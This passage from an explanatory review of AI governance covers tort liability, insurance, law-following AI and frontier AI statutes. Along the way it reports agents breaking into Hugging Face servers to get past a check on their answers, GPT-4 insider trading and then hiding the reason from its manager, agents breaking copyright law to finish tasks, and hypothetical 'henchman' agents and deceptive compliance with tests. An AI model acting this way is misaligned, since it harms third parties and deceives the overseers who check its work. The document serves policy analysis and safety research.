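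Ramakrishnan (2026) takes the concern about information further in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calling tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects. Society relies heavily on developers to discover and understand the risks of frontier AI, but a developer that tests its model for dangerous behaviour may be creating evidence for future plaintiffs. Weil's rule would limit the benefit of ignorance by charging developers for risks they should have known about as well as those they knew about, but a court would struggle to establish what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

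### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

Ramakrishnan had already debated the role of tort law with Weil in 2024. In Weil's account, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. They think it can't deal adequately with very large harms, that its doctrines change too slowly, and that strict liability might discourage innovation. They also fear that irrational developers will go ahead whatever the liability.

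Weil argues for tort law because he thinks it is hard to say how much risk a particular decision at an AI laboratory adds, but often possible to trace an injury to a particular system and its developer. By contrast, a government can tax carbon dioxide because every ton does about the same damage, though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular polluter. Liability lets the government make an AI developer pay for harm without first knowing which precautions it should have taken. Weil told the AXRP podcast that he wants a developer to be as cautious as it would be if it owned the world.

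He argues that regulators would have to write detailed rules for a technology that developers understand better than they do. Some rules would be too strict and others too lax. Even good rules would give developers little reason to look for new safety methods.

He responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that strict liability discourages a project only if its risks exceed its expected benefits to the developer. He argues that governments should directly subsidise the benefits of AI that developers can't charge for, rather than excuse developers from paying for harm. He partly accepts the points about slow courts and reckless developers. Judges can't announce their rulings in advance, so he wants legislatures to set the liability rules before the first big case. He relies on compulsory insurance to restrain developers who ignore the threat of a lawsuit.

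Given these replies, the dispute is smaller than it first appears. Weil's version of tort law needs a statute, an insurance mandate and official measurements of dangerous capabilities, and he doesn't oppose safety rules as long as they leave the right to sue in place. Van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to operate where regulation is missing. The two sides still disagree about whether officials can write useful rules now. Weil says that no set of rules short of a global ban on the most capable models would ensure safety, but a rule can be worth having without ensuring safety. For example, an order to keep hacking agents off the internet might well have protected Hugging Face, even though it wouldn't solve the alignment problem.

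Weil also lists harms that liability can't address. Nobody is likely to win damages for an election influenced by AI-generated falsehoods. In another of his examples, Meta releases a model that anyone can download, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI releases something harmful in its hurry to stay ahead. Meta contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable. Liability also gives developers too little incentive to do safety research, because one developer pays for a discovery that benefits them all, so Weil suggests prizes and subsidies.

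Weil also has doubts about enforcement. Developers could move to countries with weaker liability rules, and a court can't easily collect from a foreign company with no local assets. He proposes treaties under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but admits this may not be feasible. If governments took over the leading laboratories, the threat of damages would have little effect, since officials respond more to politics than to money. In February 2026 Weil was still presenting liability as the central pillar of AI governance, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

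Other scholars would vary the liability rule for AI by use and type of harm. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence in some cases and product liability, strict liability or special legislation in others. They also think lawmakers should consider what insurance is available before deciding how much liability is reasonable. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for businesses could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making it more expensive to insure against injury. This is a serious objection to using strict liability to compensate people for ordinary accidents, but it is weaker against Weil, whose main purpose is to prevent catastrophes that no insurance could cover.

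### The nuclear bargain

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when private companies wouldn't build nuclear power plants if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy $60 million of private insurance, provided up to $500 million more in government coverage, and limited total liability for an accident to the sum of the two.

The limit is now much higher, and the industry bears most of it. Since 2024 each large plant site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. The country's roughly 95 reactors would bring in about $15 billion, and a surcharge raises the total to around $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the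 Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then nearly $190 billion, so the American fund would cover less than a tenth of the cost of an accident that size.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes a similar bargain for frontier AI. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for these events up to a cap, and they would have to carry insurance. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a company that used its model.

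Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay. A liability cap well above a developer's own wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore make the developer pay more than it would now. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers build fewer systems without making them any more careful.

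Weil objects that Price-Anderson leaves the public bearing the risk of damage above the liability cap. He says that may be acceptable for nuclear power, because engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He also blames the safety regulations that accompanied Price-Anderson for almost entirely stifling nuclear development.

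Trout and Weil disagree most about whether it would be bad for developers to build fewer systems. Trout wants to keep insurance premiums affordable because frontier AI could bring large benefits to the public. Weil wants a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to consider waiting six months for better safety tools, and a cap on liability gives it less reason to wait.

Trout's best evidence for the nuclear model is what insurers do before an accident. American Nuclear Insurers, the only company that sells this type of liability cover to American plants, sends specialist engineers to inspect them and shares its recommendations with the operators. The operators also own a mutual insurer that requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants too. When one operator ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with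 the operator's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

This shows that private inspectors can have real power over a dangerous industry, but not how much insurance contributed to the industry's safety record, because American plants also operate under one of the strictest licensing systems in the world. AI insurers would probably have to start without such a system.

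### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the government insure risks above any possible cap. Developers of models above a set level of computing power would pay it a fee for each training run. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, the fee wouldn't depend on an accident happening first, so it could cover a system that gave no warning.

The fee would have to reflect the actual risk. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees because the government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could reduce its fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running its plant more carefully.

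His solution is a regular survey of experts, including the developers, that pays people for honest answers. It uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method from a 2004 paper by Drazen Prelec. Respondents estimate the risk and also predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. For example, if respondents expect 20% of the group to put a risk above 1%, but 35% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, each person does best by being honest, provided they expect most others to be honest.

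Developers would still gain from understating the risk, because a low estimate reduces their fees. Trout would draw most of the respondents from independent experts, fine anyone who colluded, and perhaps ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Also, if every expert were guessing, the government would only learn their honest guesses.

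The fee might share some of the fault that Trout finds in the nuclear one. He recommends basing it on computing power, and his sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for an AI system trained with a given amount. A developer that invested heavily in safety could therefore pay the same fee as a careless rival that used as much computing power. Both would pay less if the whole industry became safer, so each might wait for the other to pay for safety research.

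To address this, Trout would use the fees to match what developers spend on shared safety research. Under the formula he recommends, a project supported by many developers receives much more public money than a project supported by one. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

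A government can't compensate anyone after human extinction either, as Trout acknowledges in a footnote. For the worst risks, the scheme would work as a tax on dangerous training, not as insurance. It would avoid the constitutional limits on punitive damages, and officials would have to decide in advance how bad each disaster would be.

### Will insurers make developers careful?

Insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. By then he worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though he says it didn't fund the research.

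Trout first asks whether developers would be careless without insurance. They might be if they couldn't pay for the harm, were racing for market share, or had overconfident founders. He finds all three conditions in frontier AI. Competition may even favour overconfidence, because the developer that most underestimates the danger will move fastest.

He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that injure people who aren't the maker's customers. When a product injures its buyers, other customers may go elsewhere, which gives the maker a reason to be careful even without insurance. An escaped AI agent may harm people who were never customers, so its maker may not have that reason to be careful.

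Whether insurers then reduce the danger depends on the type of risk, customer and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for risky behaviour, refuse to cover it, or pay for safety research. But critics have documented some insurers that set prices too low to win business and others that encouraged customers to treat compliance as a formality or hide information. A competing insurer also has little reason to pay for research its rivals can use.

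For these reasons, Trout wants a mandate limited to catastrophic risks and a few major developers. It should lead to a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. Each developer would lose money if another caused a disaster, so it would want the others inspected. Trout would ban pure captives (insurers owned by the one company they cover) because a developer could use one to approve its own plans. However, a mutual owned by the largest developers could set terms that kept out new competitors.

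He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government action, and insurers' behaviour in 2026 gives him some support. *Who Pays When It Breaks*, a security newsletter, reports that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, released two exclusions that took effect in January. Insurers can use them to exclude injury and damage caused by the output of generative AI from ordinary business liability policies.

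The exclusions are optional, and other insurers or specialised policies may still cover AI. Ordinary home insurance excludes nuclear accidents, for example, because a specialised pool covers them. But the exclusions are a problem for Weil's mandate if specialised cover doesn't follow. A developer that couldn't buy a policy or raise enough capital to insure itself would be unable to release its system, whatever the system's actual risk. The mandate would then have much the same effect as refusing the developer a licence.

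## Can AI systems be designed to obey the law?

Licences, lawsuits and insurance premiums put pressure on the companies that build or use AI systems, but they change what a system does only if the company responds by building or running it differently. Some legal scholars and computer scientists therefore want developers to build law into the system itself, so that it refuses unlawful orders and does not use unlawful methods to carry out lawful ones.

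*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes legal alignment from legal regulation. Regulation places duties on people and organisations. For example, a court might order OpenAI to pay for the break-in at Hugging Face. Legal alignment means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Under this approach, OpenAI would have trained its agents to give up on a test if they could pass it only by breaking into another company's servers. The two approaches can work together, and a developer who tried to build a law-abiding system would still be responsible if it broke the law.

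Developers already write rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Kolt and colleagues object that these rules give limited help when two principles conflict, though recent versions are longer and more detailed. They also object that companies choose the rules with little public involvement. Anthropic's first constitution, for example, borrowed from Apple's terms of service. A statute passed by an elected legislature has a better claim to represent the public. Courts have also tested legal rules in real disputes, and legislatures can amend them without a company's permission. This argument depends on a working democracy, so it offers little support for aligning a system with a dictator's decrees.

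### Three uses of law

Kolt and colleagues divide the research into three directions and give an example of each:

| Use of law | Example | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal rules as content | An agent building a website respects copyright | Whether it fills the site with protected material without permission |
| Legal interpretation as a method of reasoning | A system told to "respect privacy" must decide whether to unmask an anonymous social media account | Whether it compares earlier cases and considers the instruction's purpose |
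| Legal concepts as design templates | A financial assistant stays within the authority its user gave it | How often it exceeds that authority, and how often it asks first |

Under the first approach, an AI system would act as though it had the legal duties of a human, even though the law currently places none on AI systems. The designer would have to decide which laws to include, which country's version to use and how certain they need to be that the system complies.

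The second direction concerns cases the rules don't settle. Nicholas Caputo, a lead author of the survey, connects these cases with jurisprudence, the philosophy of law, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025). Philosophers of law have long debated how a judge should decide when a rule is vague or nobody foresaw the facts. An AI system has a similar problem when its only instruction is to "respect privacy".

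Kolt and colleagues describe several methods of legal reasoning that an AI system might borrow. One is to reason by analogy with decided cases. If the system had records of refusing to identify a whistleblower and agreeing to identify someone impersonating a bank, it would compare a new request with both to find the closer match. Another method, associated with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is to choose the reading that best fits principles such as fairness. Kolt and colleagues think AI systems can't yet make the moral judgments this requires. Lawyers also use canons of construction, which are maxims for reading unclear texts. One canon is that a specific provision overrides a general one. Work by He and colleagues (2025) explores using such canons to resolve ambiguities in the rules that Anthropic's training method relies on.

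These methods would make a system's reasoning easier to criticise, but the developer would still have discretion because different methods can produce different answers. A judge who follows a statute's wording may decide a case differently from one who follows its purpose, and the developer would have to choose which judge the system imitates.

### Law as a teacher

John Nay had made a broader case in *Law Informs Code* (2023). He treats law mainly as information about what people want, whether or not anyone enforces it against an AI system. Contract law shows how people give each other instructions that can't cover every event, which is again the problem of incomplete contracts. Public law shows how a society has settled conflicts between its members. Nay argues that a system that learned both would be better at interpreting vague instructions and noticing who else its actions might hurt.

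Nay prefers law to ethics as a source of values for a whole society because nobody has an accepted procedure for choosing one ethical theory for everyone. Legislatures, despite their faults, have a procedure for making shared decisions. He also wants only people to make law, because statutes written by AI systems would be poor evidence of human values for other AI systems to learn from.

His argument is strongest for cases where an AI system misunderstands its instructions, as when the Oxford computer scientist's system prevented train crashes by keeping the trains still. But any highly capable model will probably learn a great deal of law from its ordinary training data, and making it give the law any weight is harder.

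Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, compares using law to judge when an AI system has misbehaved with using it as a source of examples of good conduct for the system to learn from. He thinks scholars have neglected the second use.

His example is a user who asks ChatGPT for a room in the top hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the 2027 Indianapolis 500 motor race. The best hotel with a vacancy charges $1,000. An equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. Boeglin divides the alignment problem into four parts and finds legal guidance on each:

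- Control: the law of authority tells the agent not to book a room without proper authorisation.
- Orientation: agency law tells it to work for the user, even if another hotel would pay OpenAI a higher commission.
- Divination, meaning working out what the user wants: the law of interpretation tells it to consider the instruction, past bookings and normal commercial practice.
- Ethics: criminal law rules out blackmailing the hotelier for a discount, whether or not the user would mind.

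The advice on control, orientation and ethics is fairly definite. The advice on divination covers where the agent should look, but the agent cannot learn from a statute or court decision whether the user is going to the race. ChatGPT currently handles this by asking the user before it takes an important step, but Boeglin thinks asking will not always be possible and would make assistants less useful.

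### Loyalty as a design template

Several scholars have proposed fiduciary law as a template for AI systems. This law governs people such as trustees and lawyers, whom others trust to act for them. A fiduciary must act in the other person's best interests and not for personal gain. An AI assistant designed to follow these rules would avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, stay within its authority and ask the user when its instructions were unclear.

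Suppose a user asks an assistant where to invest $10,000. One fund is likely to return 5% a year. Another, equally risky, is likely to return 4% but pays the assistant's developer a 1% commission. A loyal assistant recommends the first fund, which will probably earn the user an extra $100 a year but costs the developer its $100 commission. The developer therefore has a reason not to build a loyal assistant unless a statute requires it or customers can recognise loyalty and will pay for it.

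Loyalty to the user also doesn't by itself protect other people. An assistant loyal only to its user might help him defraud his neighbours. Proposals for fiduciary AI therefore combine loyalty with a duty to avoid wrongdoing, and most of the difficulty lies in the second duty.

### The law-following agent

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) worry about AI agents constrained only by loyalty to their principals. They imagine agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, which includes committing many crimes. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. Such an agent would try to avoid detection, like a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit. Unlike a human accomplice, it would have no selfish reason to betray its principal for a lighter sentence, and the principal might be able to erase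 its memory.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, meaning agents that are loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this assumption is out of date because language models can read statutes and cases as they are. They want agents to have a general motivation to obey the law rather than a fixed set of commands.

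#### Which laws count?

O'Keefe and colleagues put the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law ahead of more specialised rules, but they leave the exact list open and don't claim that an agent must obey every law perfectly. In an earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe similarly asked for compliance with a defined set of human-made rules. A commenter objected that an AI system that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This objection fails for the henchman, because its principal's preferences may be criminal, and the law exists partly to protect other people from them.

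The case for designing AI systems to obey the law is strongest in government. In a hypothetical set in 2032, a president orders the military's AI agents to assassinate her election opponent, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey such an order, and some probably would. The president may also believe that she is immune from prosecution, since the dissenting justices in a 2024 Supreme Court case read the decision that way. If the agents obey every order and the president doesn't fear prosecution, neither of the usual safeguards, disobedience by subordinates and the threat of trial, would stop her.

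#### Duties without personhood

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", an entity that can take actions of its own and owe duties. The agent would not need rights, so it would not have to be a legal person. Young children are already in the opposite position, with many rights and few duties. The main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge and reject as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for better precedents in other legal systems, including Spain's.

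A common objection is that an AI system is a tool, and nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

A legal duty placed on an AI system could matter in a lawsuit against a human, even though the system has no money to pay a fine and no fear of prison. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort. Courts could apply the same rule to OpenAI's agents only if they could call the agents' conduct tortious. The duty would also give developers a standard to build to.

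Many legal duties depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for instance, requires intent. Ayres and Balkin would stop looking for intentions in AI systems, but O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could often infer them as they do with people. A court might presume that an agent "knows" whatever its user typed into it, and might treat the agent's instructions and written reasoning as evidence of intent. They warn that written reasoning can be unreliable, so the absence of a guilty thought should not be treated as proof of innocence.

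#### When the law is unclear

An agent would look up the relevant law, reason about it and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. Doing so for every question would make the agent too slow to be useful, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect specialised AI lawyers to answer many of them. They are also open to letting an agent take some legal risk, as companies do when the law is uncertain, but they don't settle how much.

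#### What the deployer would owe

Developers and the people who direct agents would have a duty to make sure that the agents follow the law, and could be sued or fined if they didn't. But O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in government, because officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. There they want something like a licence, which would require the deployer to show that an agent follows the law before putting it to work. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the same demand and specify that the agent must obey the law even when instructed not to.

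A requirement that AI agents obey the law has to deal with demand for "henchmen", agents that would break the law for their principals. As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to a principal who would like to ignore that limit. They suggest technical measures to prevent henchmen from running on large computing systems. In government, the officials who would enforce the requirement might work for the person who wants the henchmen, so an independent court or legislature would need to be involved.

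### One order, three designs

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an AI agent to raise profits from kettle sales. The agent calculates that better reviews would bring in an extra $10,000 a month, and it finds three ways to get them. It could invent reviews, secretly refund customers who post five stars, or request reviews only from customers whose messages suggest they are happy.

American consumer law forbids the first two methods. The third is less clear, because every review is honest but together they may mislead buyers.

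An agent built for simple obedience considers only its owner's interests, not those of the people who buy a bad kettle. Suppose inventing reviews for the kettle brings in $10,000 a month, and the agent expects a 5% chance each month of a $50,000 fine. The average cost is $2,500 a month, so the agent invents the reviews. If the chance of a fine rises to 25%, the average cost is $12,500, and the agent stops.

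An agent with a fixed list of prohibitions rejects the first method because the list includes "do not write false reviews." It offers the secret refunds because they involve real customers and aren't on the list. The developer can add refunds to the list later, but the agent might then find that gift cards work as well.

An agent that interprets the law starts with the general ban on deceptive business practices and considers its purpose. Buyers rely on reviews to judge a product, and a secret refund makes a review almost as misleading as an invented one. The agent therefore rejects both methods, but it can see arguments for and against the third method.

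| Method | Simple obedience | Fixed list | Legal interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent reviews | Does it if the fine is unlikely enough | Refuses | Refuses |
| Secretly refund five-star reviewers | Does it if the fine is unlikely enough | Does it | Refuses |
| Ask only happy customers | Does it if the fine is unlikely enough | Does it | Asks a lawyer, or asks every customer for a review |

If the agent thought there was a 30% chance that the third method was illegal, its decision would depend on how much legal risk its designers allowed. That limit would affect many more people than one manager's tolerance for risk, because thousands of copies of the agent might apply it at once.

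Interpretation looks best here, but it relies on the agent aiming for the right answer. An agent pursuing the $10,000 could use its skill at interpretation to argue that the refunds were generous customer service. A fixed list is harder to argue with, and testers can check it line by line. For the most serious acts, such as helping to make a biological weapon, a designer might reasonably want both interpretation and a fixed list.

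### Do current models comply?

Most tests of AI and law have measured what models know. In LegalBench, a 2023 set of legal tasks that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, and 79.7% of its explanations passed. Language models were worse at recalling rules, with 59.2% correct. These models are now old, and access to a legal database would help with recall. But even a perfect score would show only that a model could obey the law if it tried.

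Developers also measure how often their models refuse forbidden requests. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4.5, which O'Keefe and colleagues also cite, the model refused 85% to 99% of forbidden requests, depending on the test, and complied with 71% to 85% of acceptable ones. Because such a model already refuses some acceptable requests, a company can't make it stricter without making it less useful.

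Refusal tests mostly involve users who ask for something bad, but in the kettle example the owner's request was innocent and the agent found the unlawful method itself. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in this situation by giving them harmless requests that they could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The scenarios cover areas including data protection, discrimination and scientific integrity.

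Lichkovski and Ibrahim scored the commands that each agent issued to its software tools, rather than what it said about the law, using a marking guide that cited the relevant legislation. They also ran a version in which the agent's standing instructions included the relevant legal text and an order to comply. Comparing the two versions helps to show why an agent fails. An agent that obeys the law only in the second version may have lacked information or a clear instruction, but ignorance is a poor explanation if it breaks the law in both. They say future tests should cover other legal systems, more languages and longer exchanges, in which an agent has more chances to drift into breaking the law.

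*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) introduces a similar test for American copyright law and reports that agents tend to put completing the task ahead of legal limits. It comes from the same Hebrew University laboratory as the survey by Kolt and colleagues, who had proposed such a test, so it isn't fully independent support for their view. But the result agrees with an earlier experiment by Scheurer and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 manage a simulated investment portfolio under pressure to perform. GPT-4 received an inside tip and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

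These experiments use artificial settings, and nobody has a good estimate of how often agents break the law in ordinary use. Kolt and colleagues want researchers to study deployed systems and to give people the same tasks as agents. Human employees also copy pictures without permission, so the failure rate for agents is easier to interpret alongside a human rate.

### Gaps, loopholes and unjust laws

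Even people interested in law-following AI disagree about much of it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise three days of discussion among more than forty scholars and do not try to state a consensus.

The law permits a lot of immoral behavior. It is usually legal, for example, to lie to a friend or make a child cry. Kolt and colleagues therefore call legal alignment a lower bound, which other methods would have to supplement. This also matters for catastrophic risk, because it is often legal to acquire money, computing power and political influence. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a misaligned system would seek all three. A patient agent working through a company could become very powerful before it needed to commit a crime.

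Capable AI systems might also find loopholes faster than legislatures could close them. Researchers call undiscovered legal flaws "legal zero-days", after the software flaws that hackers exploit before anyone repairs them. Kolt and colleagues suggest training systems to take what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting the law as a standard for one's own conduct instead of merely avoiding punishment. They also suggest using law-abiding systems to search for loopholes so that legislators can close them. Arranging such a search is much easier than training a system to accept the law as its own standard, but a leaked list of unrepaired loopholes would be dangerous.

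Some laws are wicked, and Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would clearly refuse to carry out laws supporting genocide or slavery. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that unfairly burdens a minority with little political power. They also worry that systems free to choose which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law. One answer is to make international human rights override national law. But someone would still have to decide when a right was at stake, and if the developer decided, it would regain some of the power that legal alignment was supposed to take away.

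Perfect obedience to a good law can also do harm. Legislatures write many rules assuming that officials will enforce them only some of the time. A perfectly obedient self-driving car would keep to the speed limit even when taking a dying passenger to hospital. The law deals with these cases partly through defences such as necessity, so an agent would need to learn the exceptions as well as the rules. If it interpreted the exceptions too generously, it could use them to excuse almost anything it did.

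### Whose law, and law for whom?

An AI agent designed to obey the law needs a way to determine which country's law to follow. Suppose a user in Ohio asks an agent to post a joke about the king of Thailand on a website that people read in both places. The joke is legal in Ohio but can lead to years in prison in Thailand. The agent could follow the law of the place where the user, the developer, the server or the readers are. If it obeyed every law that might apply, the strictest country's law would limit what it did for everyone. If it obeyed only the user's local law, people could choose a place with lenient laws.

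Kolt and colleagues would start from conflict of laws, the established rules for deciding which country's law governs a dispute. An agent could combine these rules with location data and a regularly updated legal database. This should work for many commercial transactions, where a contract often names the governing law. The approach is less promising for political speech, where countries disagree about what the law ought to protect, and users can disguise their location.

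Another difficulty is that legislators wrote most laws with people in mind. American competition law, for example, forbids rivals to agree on prices but generally allows each to notice a rival's high price and match it. People find it hard to keep prices high this way in many markets, but pricing algorithms have learned to do it in simulations without exchanging any messages. An agent that fully obeyed the law might therefore keep prices high across a whole market, and customers would lose as much as if the sellers had illegally agreed on prices.

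Kolt and colleagues accept that legislators may have to amend laws for agents that work at superhuman speed and in huge numbers. Until they do, existing law will protect less well against such agents than against people, even when the agents obey it.

### A system that knows the law and does not care

A misaligned system could know the law thoroughly and still break it whenever it expected to get away with it. The orthogonality thesis allows for this, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are a close example. They joined in even though, as METR found, they recognised the attack as unethical.

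This objection is strongest against Nay's argument, because more knowledge of the law would not have stopped those agents. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid part of it because they accept that agents won't be motivated to obey by default and ask developers to give them that motivation. But nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, so their proposal can't work until the technical half of the alignment problem is solved. Law offers a better answer to the other half, the question of what the system should be aligned with.

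That answer adds little for the worst outcomes. Killing large numbers of people is a crime in every country, and developers don't need legal scholarship to know that an AI system mustn't do it. Law is more useful where people disagree about what an agent may do, or where the danger comes from the agent's principal, as in the story of the president and the bus.

Hernandez Delgado argues that law is no more robust an alignment target than the alternatives, and that an agent might only appear to comply. If so, licences for law-following agents would have the same weakness as any other licence that relies on tests. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who trains a system to score well on legal tests may unintentionally teach it to break the law in ways the tests miss. They recommend having experts try to make the system fail in situations the standard tests don't cover, and monitoring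 it after release.

They also mention filters that check each proposed action against the law before the system can carry it out. A filter only has to block the action, so it can work even if the agent has no respect for the law. It would be most useful against conspicuous violations, such as logging in to another company's server with stolen credentials. An agent that split a crime into small, innocent-looking steps would be much harder to stop.

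## What do AI statutes and international law require about misalignment?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on very large harms from frontier AI. These laws require developers to look for dangers, describe what they do about them and report some failures. None requires developers to make their systems aligned. Such a duty would amount to a ban, since nobody knows how to guarantee alignment.

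*Article 55* of the EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". In the United States, California, New York and Illinois built their laws on one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk the same way as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

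| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | "Systemic risk", such as harm to "public health, safety, public security" | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident" | Same as California | Same as California |
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Same as California | Same as California |
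| Companies with the full duties | Any provider of such a model | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
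| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit a year later |

The laws differ most in their penalties. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while the maximum for one violation of SB 53 would be $1 million. The EU fine applies from August 2, 2026, according to RiskTemplate (2026).

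The European threshold is also ten times lower. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. This lets officials regulate a dangerous model that a developer trained with less compute.

The American states use "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters than most legal scholars do. An accident that seriously injured 51 people would qualify, but the harm must come from a single incident. If an AI system stole $2 billion through thousands of unconnected frauds over two years, the thefts would not qualify, even though their total would exceed the threshold. People could also lose control of their institutions gradually, without any incident that a developer would have to report.

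### Misalignment, or only the damage?

The American definition lists three ways a model might cause such harm: helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading "the control of its frontier developer or user". The third is closest to misalignment, but the definition excludes a model that escapes control without threatening large harm.

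Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, could be argued either way. Nobody died or was injured, so only the fourth kind could apply. The agents were trying to get around what they believed was a check on their answers. The exception for tests may not help OpenAI, because the test measured hacking and not deception. But the company could argue that the agents never tried to deceive its staff, or that copying code and a few datasets did not make a disaster with 50 victims materially more likely.

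On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in. If the incident did count, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23 had its law been in force.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, and one of its introductory recitals mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

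The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible cause, along with deception, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. Even before misalignment has done any damage, a company has to look for these tendencies, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and stop if the risk is higher. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

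Arbel and colleagues wrote that the EU's approach "fails to address misalignment concerns" and does little about self-improving systems. They were discussing the political deal of December 2023, before the final text and the code existed. The code addresses much of this criticism, since it names both problems. Their other objection, that the Act exempts military systems, still holds.

Signing the code is voluntary, but under the EU AI Act, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code also relies on tests, and a capable model might deceive its testers.

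### Promises that companies write for themselves

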